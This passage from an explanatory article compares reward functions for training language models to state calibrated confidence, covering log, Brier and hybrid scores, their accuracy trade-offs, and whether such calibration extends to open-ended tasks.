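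The logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty, so a correct answer with a stated confidence near zero can lose far more than the point it earns. Multiplying the logarithmic term by about 0.19 removes the incentive to give a wrong answer for all confidences above 1/203. In the experiments, this kept accuracy close to that of the model trained only on correctness.

### Choosing which mistake costs more

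Rewards that all favour honest numbers can still differ in how much they punish mistakes in each direction. Tan and colleagues arrange a family of them from an overconfident end to an underconfident end. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, the expected loss from stating the wrong number is:

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
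| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The hybrid gives $c$ for a correct answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so a confident mistake is penalized heavily. Every reward in the table except the correctness-only one is highest on average at a confidence of 0.7. The differences between them matter when training stops before the model reaches that confidence, or when the model can't estimate its chance of being correct exactly.

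Across three small models and several datasets, the trained models mostly followed this order. Those near the overconfident end overstated their confidence more, and the correctness-only models overstated it most. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers distorted the measured accuracy.

Leaning towards caution may reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B solved 33% of the easy DeepMath problems when trained with the hybrid, compared with 53% when trained on correctness only, although in theory the hybrid gives it no incentive to answer wrongly. The gap was much smaller on the other datasets. The plain Brier term therefore looks like the safer starting point for a developer worried about overconfidence, since the model trained with it was well calibrated on BigMath and lost little accuracy on any dataset.

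### Tasks without checkable answers

The main objection to rewarding calibration directly is that many requests have no correct answer to check against. Nobody can mark a cover letter or advice on a difficult conversation as right or wrong, and developers need a learned reward model most for tasks like these. Tan and colleagues analyze only answers that are either right or wrong.

There are two possible responses to this objection that don't go back to preferences. First, calibration learned on checkable questions may carry over to other tasks. Damani and colleagues' results support this up to a point, but all six of their other tests also had definite answers. Second, a long answer can be divided into parts that someone can check. Tan and colleagues cite a method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that attaches a confidence score to each sentence and rewards that score according to whether a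 judge finds the sentence factually correct. This method would suit a biography or a medical summary better than a poem, and it makes the reward depend on the judge's accuracy.

PPO-M can be used on any task for which people can compare two responses, which Leng and colleagues present as its advantage over methods that need correct answers. However, the confidence score it trains a model to give reflects how closely a response resembles those people preferred. A 9 after a cover letter could help a reader decide whether to ask for another draft, but it would be misleading as a probability that the letter's factual claims are true.

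The advantage is also untested on open-ended tasks, where it matters most. Leng and colleagues measured calibration only on questions with known answers, and used the open-ended benchmarks to check that general ability had not declined. Their experiments show that PPO-M can be trained on open-ended preferences without much harm, but they don't show that its confidence scores are informative on such tasks.
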